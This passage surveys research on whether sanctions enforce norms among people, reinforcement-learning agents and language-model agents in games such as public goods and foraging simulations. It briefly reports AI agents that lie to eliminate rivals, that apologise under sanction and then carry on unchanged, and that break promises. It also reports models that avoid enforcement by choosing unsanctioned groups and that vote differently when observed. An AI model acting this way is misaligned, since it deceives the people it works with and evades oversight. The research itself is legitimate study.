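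Earlier experiments had mixed results. As Andrighetto and colleagues report, Janssen and colleagues found in 2010 that cooperation did not last as well after communication combined with punishment as after communication alone. Noussair and Tucker found in 2005 that fines and disapproval points together raised cooperation more than either did alone, but punishment still reduced the groups' earnings. Disapproval points do not specify how much to contribute, which may explain part of the difference.

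What people learn from a penalty also depends on who imposes it. Alam and Rai's *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025) found that when outsiders were paid to punish, the people they punished contributed less to others. Alam and Rai argue that the payment makes both the punisher's motives and the norm less clear. A platform that pays people to find violations could therefore weaken the message of its sanctions, at least for human users.

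### When a fine increased violations

The best-known case of a sanction that backfired comes from Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*. They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about 2.70 dollars, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. They dropped it at the start of week 17. The figures below are averages of the paper's results for each centre:

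| Late collections per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16, with the fine | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and could not rule out either.

One explanation is that parents had seen the teachers' extra time as a favour they should not abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. In terms of the deterrence condition, m fell. But to explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, Gneezy and Rustichini must also assume that people go on treating something as a commodity even when it becomes free again.

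The other explanation is that parents learned from the fine that the centre was lenient. The contract did not specify what would happen to parents who came late. Suppose a parent gains 15 shekels' worth of convenience by being late but sees a 1 per cent chance that the centre will exclude the child, which would be as bad as losing 2,000 shekels. The expected loss is 20 shekels, so the parent comes on time. If the parent concludes from the fine that losing 10 shekels is the worst that can happen, being late becomes worthwhile. It stays worthwhile after the fine ends, because the parent still believes that the centre is lenient.

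This second explanation is consistent with the price account, since the fine replaced a vague but larger expected penalty with a smaller one. The explanation does not require parents to care about norms, so the same thing could happen with software agents. If a platform introduces a small fee for a violation, agents may conclude that they no longer risk a ban. The platform could avoid this by announcing that repeated violations will still lead to a ban.

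The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein criticised the study in *Discussion of 'Behavioral Economics'* (2005). In passages quoted by Econlib, an economics website, he complains that nobody checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment in ten centres and got the managers' permission for Rubinstein to call them. Lateness rose again, most among families that had often been late before, and rose further after the fine ended.

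Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) found the opposite in *Is a fine still a price?*, an independent online survey that gave participants hypothetical situations about day care and income tax. Participants expected to commit fewer violations when there was a fine, and this effect disappeared when the fine was removed. There was very little sign that fines weakened social motives. People may not predict their own behaviour well, so the survey does not refute the field studies. But both field studies come from the same two researchers and used the same small fine, so they are a weak basis for expecting fines to backfire in general. Dušek and Traxler, for example, found that speeding tickets reduced speeding.

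A message can also improve compliance without any change in the penalty. For *Promoting Rule Compliance in Daily-Life*, Apesteguia, Funk and Iriberri (2011) emailed users of Barcelona's public libraries. Users returned items earlier after a simple request, and earlier still after a reminder of the penalties for lateness. Some had probably forgotten the due date, so the effect of the simple request may have little to do with the norm.

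### Messages and hints between software agents

*Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) tested softer signals in a simulated pandemic. A hundred agents, 30 of them initially infected, moved between their homes, a park, a café and a vaccination clinic. They learned by trial and error under a norm that barred infected agents from public places. The sanction was forced quarantine, which reduced an agent's reward by 1.

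A "tell" was an explicit message about the possible sanction for a violation, and the learning program gave it half the weight of a real sanction. A "hint", such as coldness towards someone with symptoms, had 30 per cent of that sanction's weight. Agents that received hints also had an internal reward or penalty of 0.5, representing pleasure or guilt. Another version used expressed emotions, which had this internal effect but gave no information about future sanctions.

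Tzeng and colleagues kept the total amount of communication equal across versions. In the sanctions-only version, agents used sanctions 38 per cent of the time. In the other versions, they used sanctions 20 per cent of the time and a softer signal 18 per cent.

| Signals available | Healthy | Dead | Vaccinated | Infected agents staying at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 41% | 82% | 61% |
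| Sanctions only | 78% | 20% | 37% | 96% |
| Sanctions and tells | 76% | 21% | 35% | 95% |
| Sanctions and expressed emotions | 67% | 29% | 33% | 95% |
| Sanctions and hints | 98% | 2% | 94% | 99% |

Tells replaced almost half of the sanctions with hardly any loss of compliance. Hints did best on every measure, but their large lead in health probably came more from vaccination than from the norm, since nearly all infected agents stayed at home in every version with sanctions. Sanctions may have discouraged vaccination because the norm also kept apparently infected agents out of the clinic, and a healthy agent looked ill 20 per cent of the time, but this does not explain why hints avoided the problem.

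The comparison also doesn't show that a signal works better because it is soft, because a hint, with its internal penalty included, could count for up to 0.8 of a sanction, compared with 0.5 for a tell. In the simulation, every signal was honest and every agent understood it. But agents that lie to get rid of rivals, like those in Ye and Steinhardt's experiments, could also send false warnings.

Agents may also come to respond to disapproval without a programmer specifying how. In *Normative Feeling* (Anagnou, Polani and Salge, 2025), simulated agents ate from a shared resource, and a "mood" variable could change how much they ate. The agents that gathered the most energy reproduced. When agents only competed for food, they evolved to eat more in a bad mood, and the resource ran out. They evolved to eat less in a bad mood when they could also take energy from greedy agents. Earlier penalties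 had made a bad mood a warning of sanctions, so agents could then restrain one another by affecting mood, without burdensome enforcement.

### Choosing a sanction to suit the violation

An enforcer that can choose between a warning, a fine and exclusion needs a way to decide. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a programming language that keeps norms and sanctions separate. A norm can trigger several sanction rules, each with its own conditions. In one example, an agent that misses a deadline is fined unless it is dealing with an emergency. A second agent must apply the fine, and the system removes this second agent if it doesn't.

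Enforcers in this design keep a record of past violations, the sanctions they applied and how well those worked. Yan and colleagues illustrate it with a yoghurt-bottling plant, where one agent controls a valve and another supervises the filling station:

| Situation | Sanction |
|---|---|
| The valve agent has a poor record of filling bottles accurately | The supervisor has it correct its estimate of the flow rate |
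| Three violations in a row | The supervisor has it start a cleaning procedure |
| Five violations in a row | The plant stops sending orders to the station or calls a person to repair it |

The first two sanctions correct the cause of the violation, which might be a poor estimate or a blocked valve. They do not work as prices, because the valve agent gains nothing by filling a bottle badly. A fine would be useless unless it led the agent to find the fault. Yan and colleagues programmed the example but left tests in the real plant to future work. They also left out the components that would check whether a sanction had worked and revise the rules.

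### Which account fits software agents

For a program designed solely to maximise its payoff, a sanction works only as a price. Telling the program that it "should not" do something changes its behaviour only if the message helps it predict a penalty. A message can do this by identifying which recent action was the violation, which the program would otherwise have to work out from the penalty alone, and by warning of a larger penalty next time. This works on any agent that can interpret the message and plan ahead, provided the warning is credible.

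Agents give a norm weight of its own only if designers, training or selection have made them do so. Villatoro and colleagues programmed their simulated agents this way, while those in *Normative Feeling* evolved the trait under real penalties. In an open system, the operator does not know how outsiders built their agents, so it is safer to assume that a sanction works only as a price. Penalties should therefore be large enough to deter an agent with m = 0. Stating the norm with each penalty takes little extra effort and may let the operator penalise agents less often.

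Some agents may even have values that oppose the norm, which makes m negative. With a gain of 2 and m = −1, the average sanction has to exceed 3. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) discuss systems in which the values of people and their software agents support or conflict with the norms. They propose that the organisation revise the norm or that the agents reconsider their values, consulting the people they represent if necessary. They would treat repeated violations as possible evidence that the norm is flawed, and let agents test it through low-risk violations that they have to justify.

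This research agenda reports no experiments, but it identifies a basic problem, the lack of a measure that distinguishes agents that have internalised a norm from agents that comply because they fear sanctions. Compliance rates can't separate the two while enforcement is working. Switching enforcement off, as Andrighetto and Villatoro did, can reveal the difference, but only if the agents know that it is off. Otherwise, an agent that cares only about the penalty will keep complying until it discovers that violations are no longer punished.

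## Do agents that learn by trial and error come to obey and enforce norms?

An agent that gives no weight to norms for their own sake can still learn to obey them if its violations lead to penalties. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each step, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the program is a neural network, a large formula with adjustable numbers. It may start with only the pixels of a game screen and no information about norms or punishment. The players and the regulator in the earlier resource game also learned by reinforcement.

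Sanctions are hard to learn from because a penalty is only a number and doesn't show which action caused it. An agent penalised after fifty steps has to work out which of them was responsible, a difficulty researchers call the credit assignment problem. When agents enforce a norm themselves, they also have to learn how to punish. Until some of them can reliably find and penalise violators, the others have little reason to comply.

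### A berry that poisons its eater later

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studied how agents learn to obey and enforce norms in a foraging game. Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, moved around a small grid for 1,000 steps and ate berries. There were 24 kinds of berry, each a different colour and each worth 4 points. One kind was poisonous. Starting 100 steps after eating one, an agent got only 1 point per berry.

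The agents could also fire a "punishing beam" at one another. In some populations, the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that ate it became marked. Other agents saw it in a different colour, but the agent could not see its own mark. Hitting a marked agent removed the mark and earned the punisher a bonus:

| | Punisher | Target | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target is unmarked** | −20 | −35 | −55 |
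| **Target is marked** | +15 | −35 | −20 |

Without a taboo, agents never learned to avoid the poison. By the time the poison took effect, they had eaten many other berries. They also discounted later rewards by 1 per cent per step, so a loss 100 steps away counted for only about 37 per cent of its size.

When the taboo was in place, agents soon spent less time poisoned. After the initial learning period, the group also earned more points in total, even after subtracting those lost through punishment. A berry is worth 4 points and the penalty is 35, so an agent does better to avoid the taboo berry once the risk of punishment exceeds about 11 per cent, whether or not it has learned anything about the poison.

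*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), an earlier version of the study, compares this to the practice among some Latin American groups of cooking maize with ash. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a serious disease, but the cooks generally know only that it is their tradition.

The poison harmed only the agent that ate it, and berries were plentiful, so private and global goals did not conflict over what to eat. The taboo worked by replacing the poison's delayed harm with an earlier sanction. The experiment shows that sanctions can help agents learn what is good for them, which is easier than getting them to give something up for the group.

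### Why a pointless rule helped

In a third set of populations, a harmless berry was also taboo. Köster and colleagues call this a "silly rule" because following it has no direct benefit. For part of the training, these populations earned the most, even though the extra rule made agents give up good food and each correct punishment still took 20 points from the group.

The extra rule raised group earnings only temporarily. The researchers divided the training, which lasted about a billion steps, into ten equal periods. Group earnings were significantly higher with the rule in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, but the difference in the sixth was no longer significant after correcting for ten comparisons.

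Köster and colleagues explain the advantage by the order in which agents learned. Agents first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then became good at hitting marked ones, and only then learned to avoid taboo berries. Chasing and hitting a violator takes the same skill whichever taboo it broke, but agents have to learn to avoid each taboo berry separately. A second taboo produced more violators early in training, which gave agents more practice at punishing. Once they punished reliably, both taboos became easier to learn. Later in training, agents with two taboo berries ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with one.

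To test this explanation, the researchers stopped further learning and put single agents in an otherwise empty room with one object. Agents that had trained with the extra rule were quicker to punish a marked agent and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry. Among the 15 populations with only the useful taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training tended to spend less time poisoned in the second fifth (a correlation of −0.79). The correlation was weaker in the 15 populations with the extra rule (−0.39) and could be due to chance.

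If practice at punishing is what matters, a designer might drop the extra rule once agents have learned to punish, or include some agents that break the existing rules instead of adding a new one. The study did not test either approach.

The researchers also gave their agents a lot of help by having the program define what was taboo, mark every violator and give extra reward for punishing one. Köster and colleagues compare this to medieval Iceland, where an official "law speaker" could declare an act unlawful but private citizens enforced the law. Because the extra reward makes punishing worthwhile for the punisher, second-order free-riding does not arise. The researchers say they have not shown why such rewards would exist.

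### Learning what the group disapproves of

Agents can also work out the rule for themselves from a public record of sanctions, as in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021). For every occasion when one agent could have punished another, the record shows what the potential punisher saw and whether it punished. Each agent uses these examples to train a classifier, a program that estimates how likely the group is to disapprove of what the agent now sees.

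The agent then receives an internal reward for punishing in line with the group. It gains α if it punishes when its classifier estimates the chance of disapproval at 50 per cent or more, and loses β if it punishes when the estimate is lower. If it does not punish, it neither gains nor loses. In the main experiments, β was twice α.

This reward can turn a chance difference in punishment into a norm. Suppose that untrained agents punish planters of green berries in 55 per cent of encounters and planters of red berries in 45 per cent. An accurate classifier predicts disapproval only for the green planters. Agents therefore gain α for punishing green planters and lose β for punishing red ones, so the small difference grows and agents learn to plant red. If the percentages were reversed, the group would settle on green. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

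The method was tested in two games. In the first, agents could replant berry patches in red, green or blue, and each colour grew faster the more of it there was. Half the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half got twice as much from green. In the second, apples grew well only if agents concentrated on cleaning one of two kinds of pollution. The agents therefore had to agree on one kind of work and do their share of it. An agent took on the colour of its latest work and turned grey when it ate, so the others could recognise free riders.

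In both games, groups with the classifier coordinated better and earned more than groups of ordinary learners. The earnings include losses from punishment but not the internal reward. Agents with the classifier punished about as often as ordinary learners in the berry game and more often in the pollution game, so the gain came from punishing different behaviour.

The groups did not always settle on the best norm available. Some settled on blue berries, although every agent preferred red or green to blue. Like peer punishment in general, the method can stabilise whatever norm the group happens to enforce, and Vinitsky and colleagues accept that in some games it might select only harmful norms.

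The classifier also had to stop learning after 50 million steps. When it kept learning, earnings rose sharply and then fell. One possible reason is that a suppressed behaviour no longer appears in the public record, so the classifier can no longer recognise it and the behaviour returns. Similarly, vengefulness declined in Axelrod's metanorms game once there were no defections left to punish. In another test, agents that learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves still did better than ordinary learners, but worse than agents with the public record.

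### When punishing brings no bonus

Both studies rewarded agents for punishing. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) included ordinary self-interested learners that could punish others but lost as much as their target when they did. These agents failed to establish cooperation in any of four games.

The same experiments show how a bonus can go wrong. In the Coin Game, two agents collect coins in two colours. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is in the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Tang and colleagues tested a method called the Classifier Norm Model, the same name as Vinitsky's method, though they cite a different paper for it. Both agents ended up punishing every action and collected no coins. A plausible reason is that if both agents punish everything, doing so becomes the norm, and each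 earns its internal reward by conforming to it.

Tang and colleagues' own method has no such bonus. Each agent trains a network to predict which actions by another agent would hurt it most, and punishes those actions in proportion to the predicted harm. At first, it punishes every defection it detects. It then reduces the probability of punishment to

1 − (share of past periods in which punishment failed to reduce defection)

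For example, if punishment failed in three of the last ten periods, the agent punishes 70 per cent of defections. This keeps it from wasting points on punishing opponents that never respond.

In a public goods game with five players, each player can contribute 1 unit, which the game triples and divides equally. A contributor gets back 0.6, so it loses 0.4. If each of the other four takes δ from anyone who holds back, contributing changes a player's payoff by

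0.6 − 1 + 4δ

An agent therefore does better by contributing when δ exceeds 0.1. In the simulations, however, agents with δ = 0.2 cooperated fully only if the punisher lost no more than 0.4 by punishing. With δ = 0.3 or more, they cooperated fully at every loss tested. Learners seem to need a larger δ than the deterrence condition suggests.

The choice of target mattered a great deal. In the Coin Game, the two agents collected a total of 24.6 points with the trained network but only 0.01 with a random one. The method did best in all four games, but it does not solve second-order free-riding. A fixed formula decides when an agent punishes, and the agent learns only how to play the rest of the game, so its owner could still gain by switching the formula off.

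### Paying agents to do unpaid work

Some groups need their members to do different things. *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) simulated a settlement of 100 agents, each with eight neighbours. Every agent repeatedly chose one of four roles. Foragers earned food, and hunters earned more if enough of their neighbours hunted too. Cleaners and soldiers earned nothing, but without cleaners waste reduced everyone's food, and without soldiers raiders could steal it.

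Self-interested learners all became foragers, and none cleaned or stood guard. Hunting would have brought higher rewards, but at least five agents in a neighbourhood had to try it at the same time, which rarely happened by chance.

In this model, a norm is a table that gives the amount an agent in one role pays to, or takes from, a neighbour in another. With four roles, the table has 16 entries. As an invented example, suppose hunters earn 4 points each and a cleaner earns nothing. If the norm makes each of a cleaner's eight neighbours pay it 0.6, the cleaner receives 4.8 and a hunter with one cleaner nearby keeps 3.4. The cleaner then earns more than the hunter, so a selfish agent will choose to clean.

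The program started with a random table, changed it slightly, let the agents relearn their roles, and kept the change if the group's average payoff rose. The resulting norms mostly redistributed income towards the unpaid roles. The groups came close to the best arrangement that a direct search over everyone's roles could find. They also did better than agents programmed to care about their neighbours' payoffs.

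In a second game, agents grazed a shared pasture and could choose to be workers, who earned nothing but could help the grass grow. Some agents became workers even when the work had no effect on the grass. This still helped the group, because workers did not graze.

Unlike SENSE, which keeps norms that benefit the individual, this search keeps norms that benefit the group, so it can find norms that agents would not adopt by themselves. But the agents must make the payments, which Yaman and colleagues justify by assuming a metanorm that forces everyone to take part. A platform could get the same effect by making the transfers itself, but enforcement would then no longer be decentralised.

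### Learning a norm by watching others

Learning by trial and error is slow, and an agent has to break a norm, often many times, before it learns to obey it. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that learn by watching others instead. Each agent assumes the others pursue their own interests within a shared set of norms. If another agent passes up something that agent would normally want, the observer infers that a norm may be the reason.

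Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of a norm against taking apples from other agents' territory. It sees a neighbour leave such an apple alone, which it would expect 90 per cent of the time if the norm existed and 20 per cent if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the norm exists rise by a factor of 90/20 = 4.5. The probability rises from 5 to 19 per cent, and three more such observations raise it to 52, then 83, then 96 per cent.

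In the main experiment, a newcomer joined three experienced agents who followed five norms about harvesting apples, cleaning a river and paying the cleaner. The newcomer had 68 candidate norms to choose from and identified 83 per cent of the real ones on average within 300 steps, whereas Köster's agents needed many millions of steps.

That comparison favors the agents that learned by watching. They started with a list of possible norms, could see everything and already knew how to plan, while Köster's agents had to learn even how to move. They were also programmed to dislike breaking any norm they believed in, so they needed no sanctions to comply, whereas a selfish agent that learns a norm by watching still needs a reason to follow it.

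The watchers also adopted too many norms, only about a third of which were real. One false norm forbade moving when the river was more than 55 per cent polluted, a situation that never arose because the cleaners did their job. The newcomer was also unsure about a real norm that obliged farmers to pay their cleaner, because farmers often failed to catch up with the cleaner in time.

When new agents gradually replaced the old ones, prohibitions survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Duties that applied to a single role died out even when agents lived for 600 steps, since a newcomer had few other agents in its role to watch. Groups that started without norms eventually agreed on some, but many of these were useless.

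Written rules that nobody follows can also mislead a newcomer. *Normative Modules* (2024) tested language-model agents in an orchard where one or more institutions announced which harvesting behaviour they approved of. Agents with an added component for learning norms were quicker to find the institution that the group followed and better at ignoring one that it did not.

### How newer agents compare

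*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared language models, reinforcement learners and people on norms they could not have known beforehand. A newcomer enters a simulated place such as a café, where a hidden and arbitrary norm might require agents to leave by a certain door or queue in a zigzag. Anyone who breaks the norm gets a visible red cross. The program assigns these penalties, so the newcomer has to learn to obey the norm but not to enforce it.

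Language models and people had 200 steps to learn each norm. The reinforcement learners trained separately on every norm for a million steps. The table gives the share of later tests in which the newcomer finished its task without breaking the norm:

| | Same layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Best human result for each norm | 88% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
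| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Reinforcement learners (two versions) | 8.0% and 12.7% | 2.0% for both |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |

The human figure overstates how well a typical person did, because about four people tried each norm and only the best result counted. The language models learned far more from 200 steps than the reinforcement learners did from a million, and they could apply most of what they learned in a new place.

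Penalties also seem to have stopped the reinforcement learners from doing their tasks. One version reached all its goals when it trained without penalties for violations and collisions, but only about 11 per cent when it trained with penalties, possibly because it learned to avoid sanctions by not attempting its task.

The language models learned mainly from their own violations. Their beliefs about the norm improved less after they saw another agent break it, and hardly at all after they saw agents comply. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, wrongly believed that agents must not move near members of another group. It saw 173 such moves go unpunished, but revised this belief only after it was penalized itself. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, either alone or along with learning from their own mistakes.

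If an operator leaves such agents to discover a norm through sanctions, each newcomer will therefore probably break it first. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm doubled its success rate. Where the norms are unwritten, training may help a little. Li and colleagues trained a small language model to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions. Its success rate on similar new norms rose from 0 to 13.7 per cent, but it still learned almost nothing from watching other agents.

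## Do sanctions work on language-model agents?

A language model that has worked out a norm in *NormGym* gains almost nothing by breaking it, whereas in a public goods game it gains by breaking the norm in every round, so a sanction has to outweigh that gain each time. In public goods games that researchers have run with language models since 2024, the option to punish helped some groups, made no difference to others and lowered contributions in several.

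### Why the payoff arithmetic may not carry over

The deterrence condition describes an agent that compares its gain from a violation with the average sanction. A language model may not do this. It receives payoffs only as text in a prompt, alongside its other instructions, and its training also affects how it responds.

Anagnou and Salge argue that nobody can infer the norms of language-model agents from a table of payoffs. They use the word "stake" for anything an agent acts as if it cares about. Some stakes come from the prompt, such as an instruction to collect as many points as possible. Others arise unintentionally from training. Anagnou and Salge cite a 2026 experiment by Bito and colleagues in which models voted in a simulated meeting on a question with no right answer. Five of the six models sided with the other participants more often when those participants could react to their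 vote, for example because the ballot was not secret.

Outside the laboratory, an agent's goals seldom have numerical values. A purchasing agent may be instructed to get a good deal and also have a trained tendency to be helpful, even to the supplier's agent. Without such values, a designer can't calculate how large a fine would stop the agent from breaking a norm. In the deterrence condition, training gives the norm a weight m that the designer doesn't know and that may differ between models.

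Anagnou and Salge also warn that a model may apologise and promise to change when sanctioned, then carry on as before. A harsher sanction that changes only the apology has no deterrent effect, so experiments have to measure what agents do rather than what they say.

### Agents that choose whether to face sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let language models choose between a group with rewards and punishments and a group without them, as Gürerk and colleagues had done with people. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model each chose a group, and each copy then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend up to 20 further tokens on rewarding or punishing other members. Each token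 spent either gave another member 1 token or took 3 away.

Deterrence should have been easy here. If all seven agents join the group with sanctions, each gets back 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of every token it contributes, so an agent that contributes nothing saves about 15.4 tokens. But it loses 18 tokens if each of the other six spends one token to punish it.

| | Average contribution | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer |
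|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 | close to 0% by the end |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
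| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

The bottom five rows show reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. These models contributed less than the others, and o1-mini's contributions eventually collapsed. In one explanation of its choice, o1-mini correctly reasoned from the payoffs that it would earn the most by contributing nothing in the group without sanctions, which had no way to enforce cooperation. Sanctions might have worked on such an agent, but it could avoid them by choosing that group.

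People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. Punishment reduces the group's total earnings because each token spent on it destroys four, whereas a reward only moves a token from one agent to another. GPT-4o, which never punished anyone, earned slightly more than Llama-3.3-70B (48.1 tokens a round against 46.8), even though Llama contributed five tokens more per agent.

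The agents chose their own groups, so the table does not show that sanctions caused cooperation. Every copy of o3-mini at medium effort joined the group with sanctions, yet they contributed about 11 tokens throughout. GPT-4o-mini contributed more, though it spent two-fifths of its time in the group without sanctions. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and the figures for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run.

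### When the option to punish lowered contributions

Two 2026 studies of open-weight models kept agents in fixed groups of four and compared games with and without a punishment stage. Each agent received 20 tokens in each of ten rounds, and the payoffs were the same as in Fehr and Gächter's experiment with people.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft, tested six sizes of one older model family, Qwen 2.5. In comparable human experiments, the option to punish raises final contributions by about 12 tokens, from 3.0 to 15.2. In these models it lowered them:

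| Parameters (billions) | Final contribution without punishment | With punishment | Change | Extra punishment per extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

Who was punished partly explains these results. A positive number in the last column means that agents punished high contributors more than low ones, which gives everyone a reason to contribute less. Three of the models did this. The largest model punished low contributors more, and its contributions fell by only half a token. But the 3-billion model had the largest fall without favouring either target, so the choice of target cannot fully explain the differences.

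People who punish high contributors may be taking revenge for earlier punishment. Among language-model agents, Teo found almost no relation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next. Two of the three models that targeted high contributors already did so in the first round, before any agent had been punished.

The agents may not have known that they were being punished. Human players know that others can punish them, but the contribution prompts that Teo prints do not mention punishment. They list what each member contributed and what the agent earned. An agent that was punished after contributing a lot may have seen only that it earned less than usual, and the natural conclusion would be to contribute less next time.

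Teo also gave the same sanction four different names. No name was consistently best, but changing the name could affect the results more than adding the punishment stage did. The 14-billion-parameter model ended on 10.7 tokens when the prompt used the word "punishment" and on 5.9 when it used "points". With the word "fee", the 7-billion-parameter model contributed 16.0 tokens, slightly more than it did without a punishment stage. The program recorded replies it could not interpret as decisions not to punish, so the records probably understate how much the agents tried to punish.

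*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested a wider range of models in the same kind of game. Final contributions fell in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by about half the endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment (rank correlation −0.84). Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never punished, and their contributions did not change.

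These groups had little free-riding for punishment to correct. People who play without punishment contribute about 15 per cent of their endowment by the last round, whereas eight of the eleven models with complete results still contributed at least 78 per cent. Yet the typical agent spent 2.5 points a round on punishing others, and each of those points took 3 from its target. Counting both the points spent and the points taken, punishment destroyed an average of 10 points per agent each round, or half of the endowment.

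### Punishment over several generations

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) let strategies evolve over ten generations. In each generation, twelve copies of a model played 12 rounds of a donor game, in which one agent could give units to another and the recipient received twice as much. No two agents met more than once, so a donor had to rely on information about how the recipient had treated others. The six richest agents survived to the next generation, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

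In one version, a donor could also spend x units to take 2x from the recipient. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which already cooperated best, used this option sparingly and earned somewhat more than without it. Gemini 1.5 Flash punished too much and lost resources, and GPT-4o did not benefit either. Claude's strategies also became more discriminating over the generations. Some considered how a recipient's earlier partners had behaved, which lets a donor tell selfishness from a justified refusal to give. Results still varied a good deal between runs of the same model.

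In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024) rebuilt Axelrod's norms game with seven copies of GPT-4. The prompt gave each agent a level of boldness and vengefulness. Agents could take a test honestly or cheat for about 30 extra points, and everyone then saw who had cheated. In the discussion that followed, an agent could give up 20 points to take 90 from another.

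Groups of bold and vengeful agents punished the most, but not always for cheating. In two of ten runs, nearly everyone cheated, and agents punished those who had punished a cheater, on the grounds that they were disturbing the group's order. In two other runs, a cheater retaliated when an honest agent punished a fellow cheater. Horiguchi and colleagues call this a kind of metanorm, though unlike Axelrod's, it protected cheating.

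When the researchers let agents with higher scores reproduce, the population drifted towards moderate boldness and vengefulness, and punishment eliminated the cheaters that appeared. The program selected which agents reproduced, so this result does not show that the model learned anything from being punished.

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), a preliminary study of eight agents with strategies set by the prompt, found that cooperation depended on the size of the penalty. When the prompt let the model choose the size, defectors took over by the second generation, presumably because the model chose penalties that were too small. When the prompt stated larger penalties, the population moved to cooperation, as expected from the payoffs.

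### Giving one agent the power to punish

Peers may punish too much or choose the wrong target, so a designer might give the job of punishing to one agent. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested managers in groups of five. The game again multiplied contributions by 1.6. The manager saw what each worker contributed and could spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishments and 10 on rewards. Each token lowered or raised the target's payoff by 3. In most versions, the agents elected the manager every five rounds.

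The paper's headline result is that Grok 3 cooperated 16 per cent of the time by itself and 100 per cent with a manager. But the agents with a manager could also send messages, and the agents without one could not. A separate experiment allows a fairer comparison:

| Share of decisions to contribute something | No manager, no messages | Messages only | Messages and a manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 4.5–16% | 95% | 100% |
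| Qwen Plus | 0% | 62% | 56–76% |

Messages account for most of the improvement. The results also vary a lot by chance. Seyedin and colleagues twice tested Gemini 2.5 Flash without a manager or messages, and it cooperated 96 per cent of the time in one experiment and 55.5 per cent in the other.

Mixed groups provide better evidence for the manager. In these groups, each of the five agents ran on a different model, and all could send messages. With an elected manager, every mix cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time. Without one, the five mixes that included Qwen cooperated between 80.5 and 90 per cent of the time, and the mix without Qwen 99.5 per cent. Managers therefore seem to have helped where one member was inclined to free-ride. However, each mix without a manager had only two runs, and contributing even one token counted as cooperation.

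Managers did not always need to punish or reward workers. When Seyedin and colleagues put a manager running on Claude, Grok or GPT-4o in charge of four Qwen workers, the group cooperated 91 to 95 per cent of the time without the manager punishing or rewarding anyone. The threat of punishment may have been enough, or the workers may have followed the manager's example.

Making punishments public also kept Claude, GPT-4o and Grok more honest. They broke none of their promises to contribute when everyone could see who was punished and why, and 2 to 4 per cent when punishments were anonymous. Qwen broke about 21 per cent of its promises either way.
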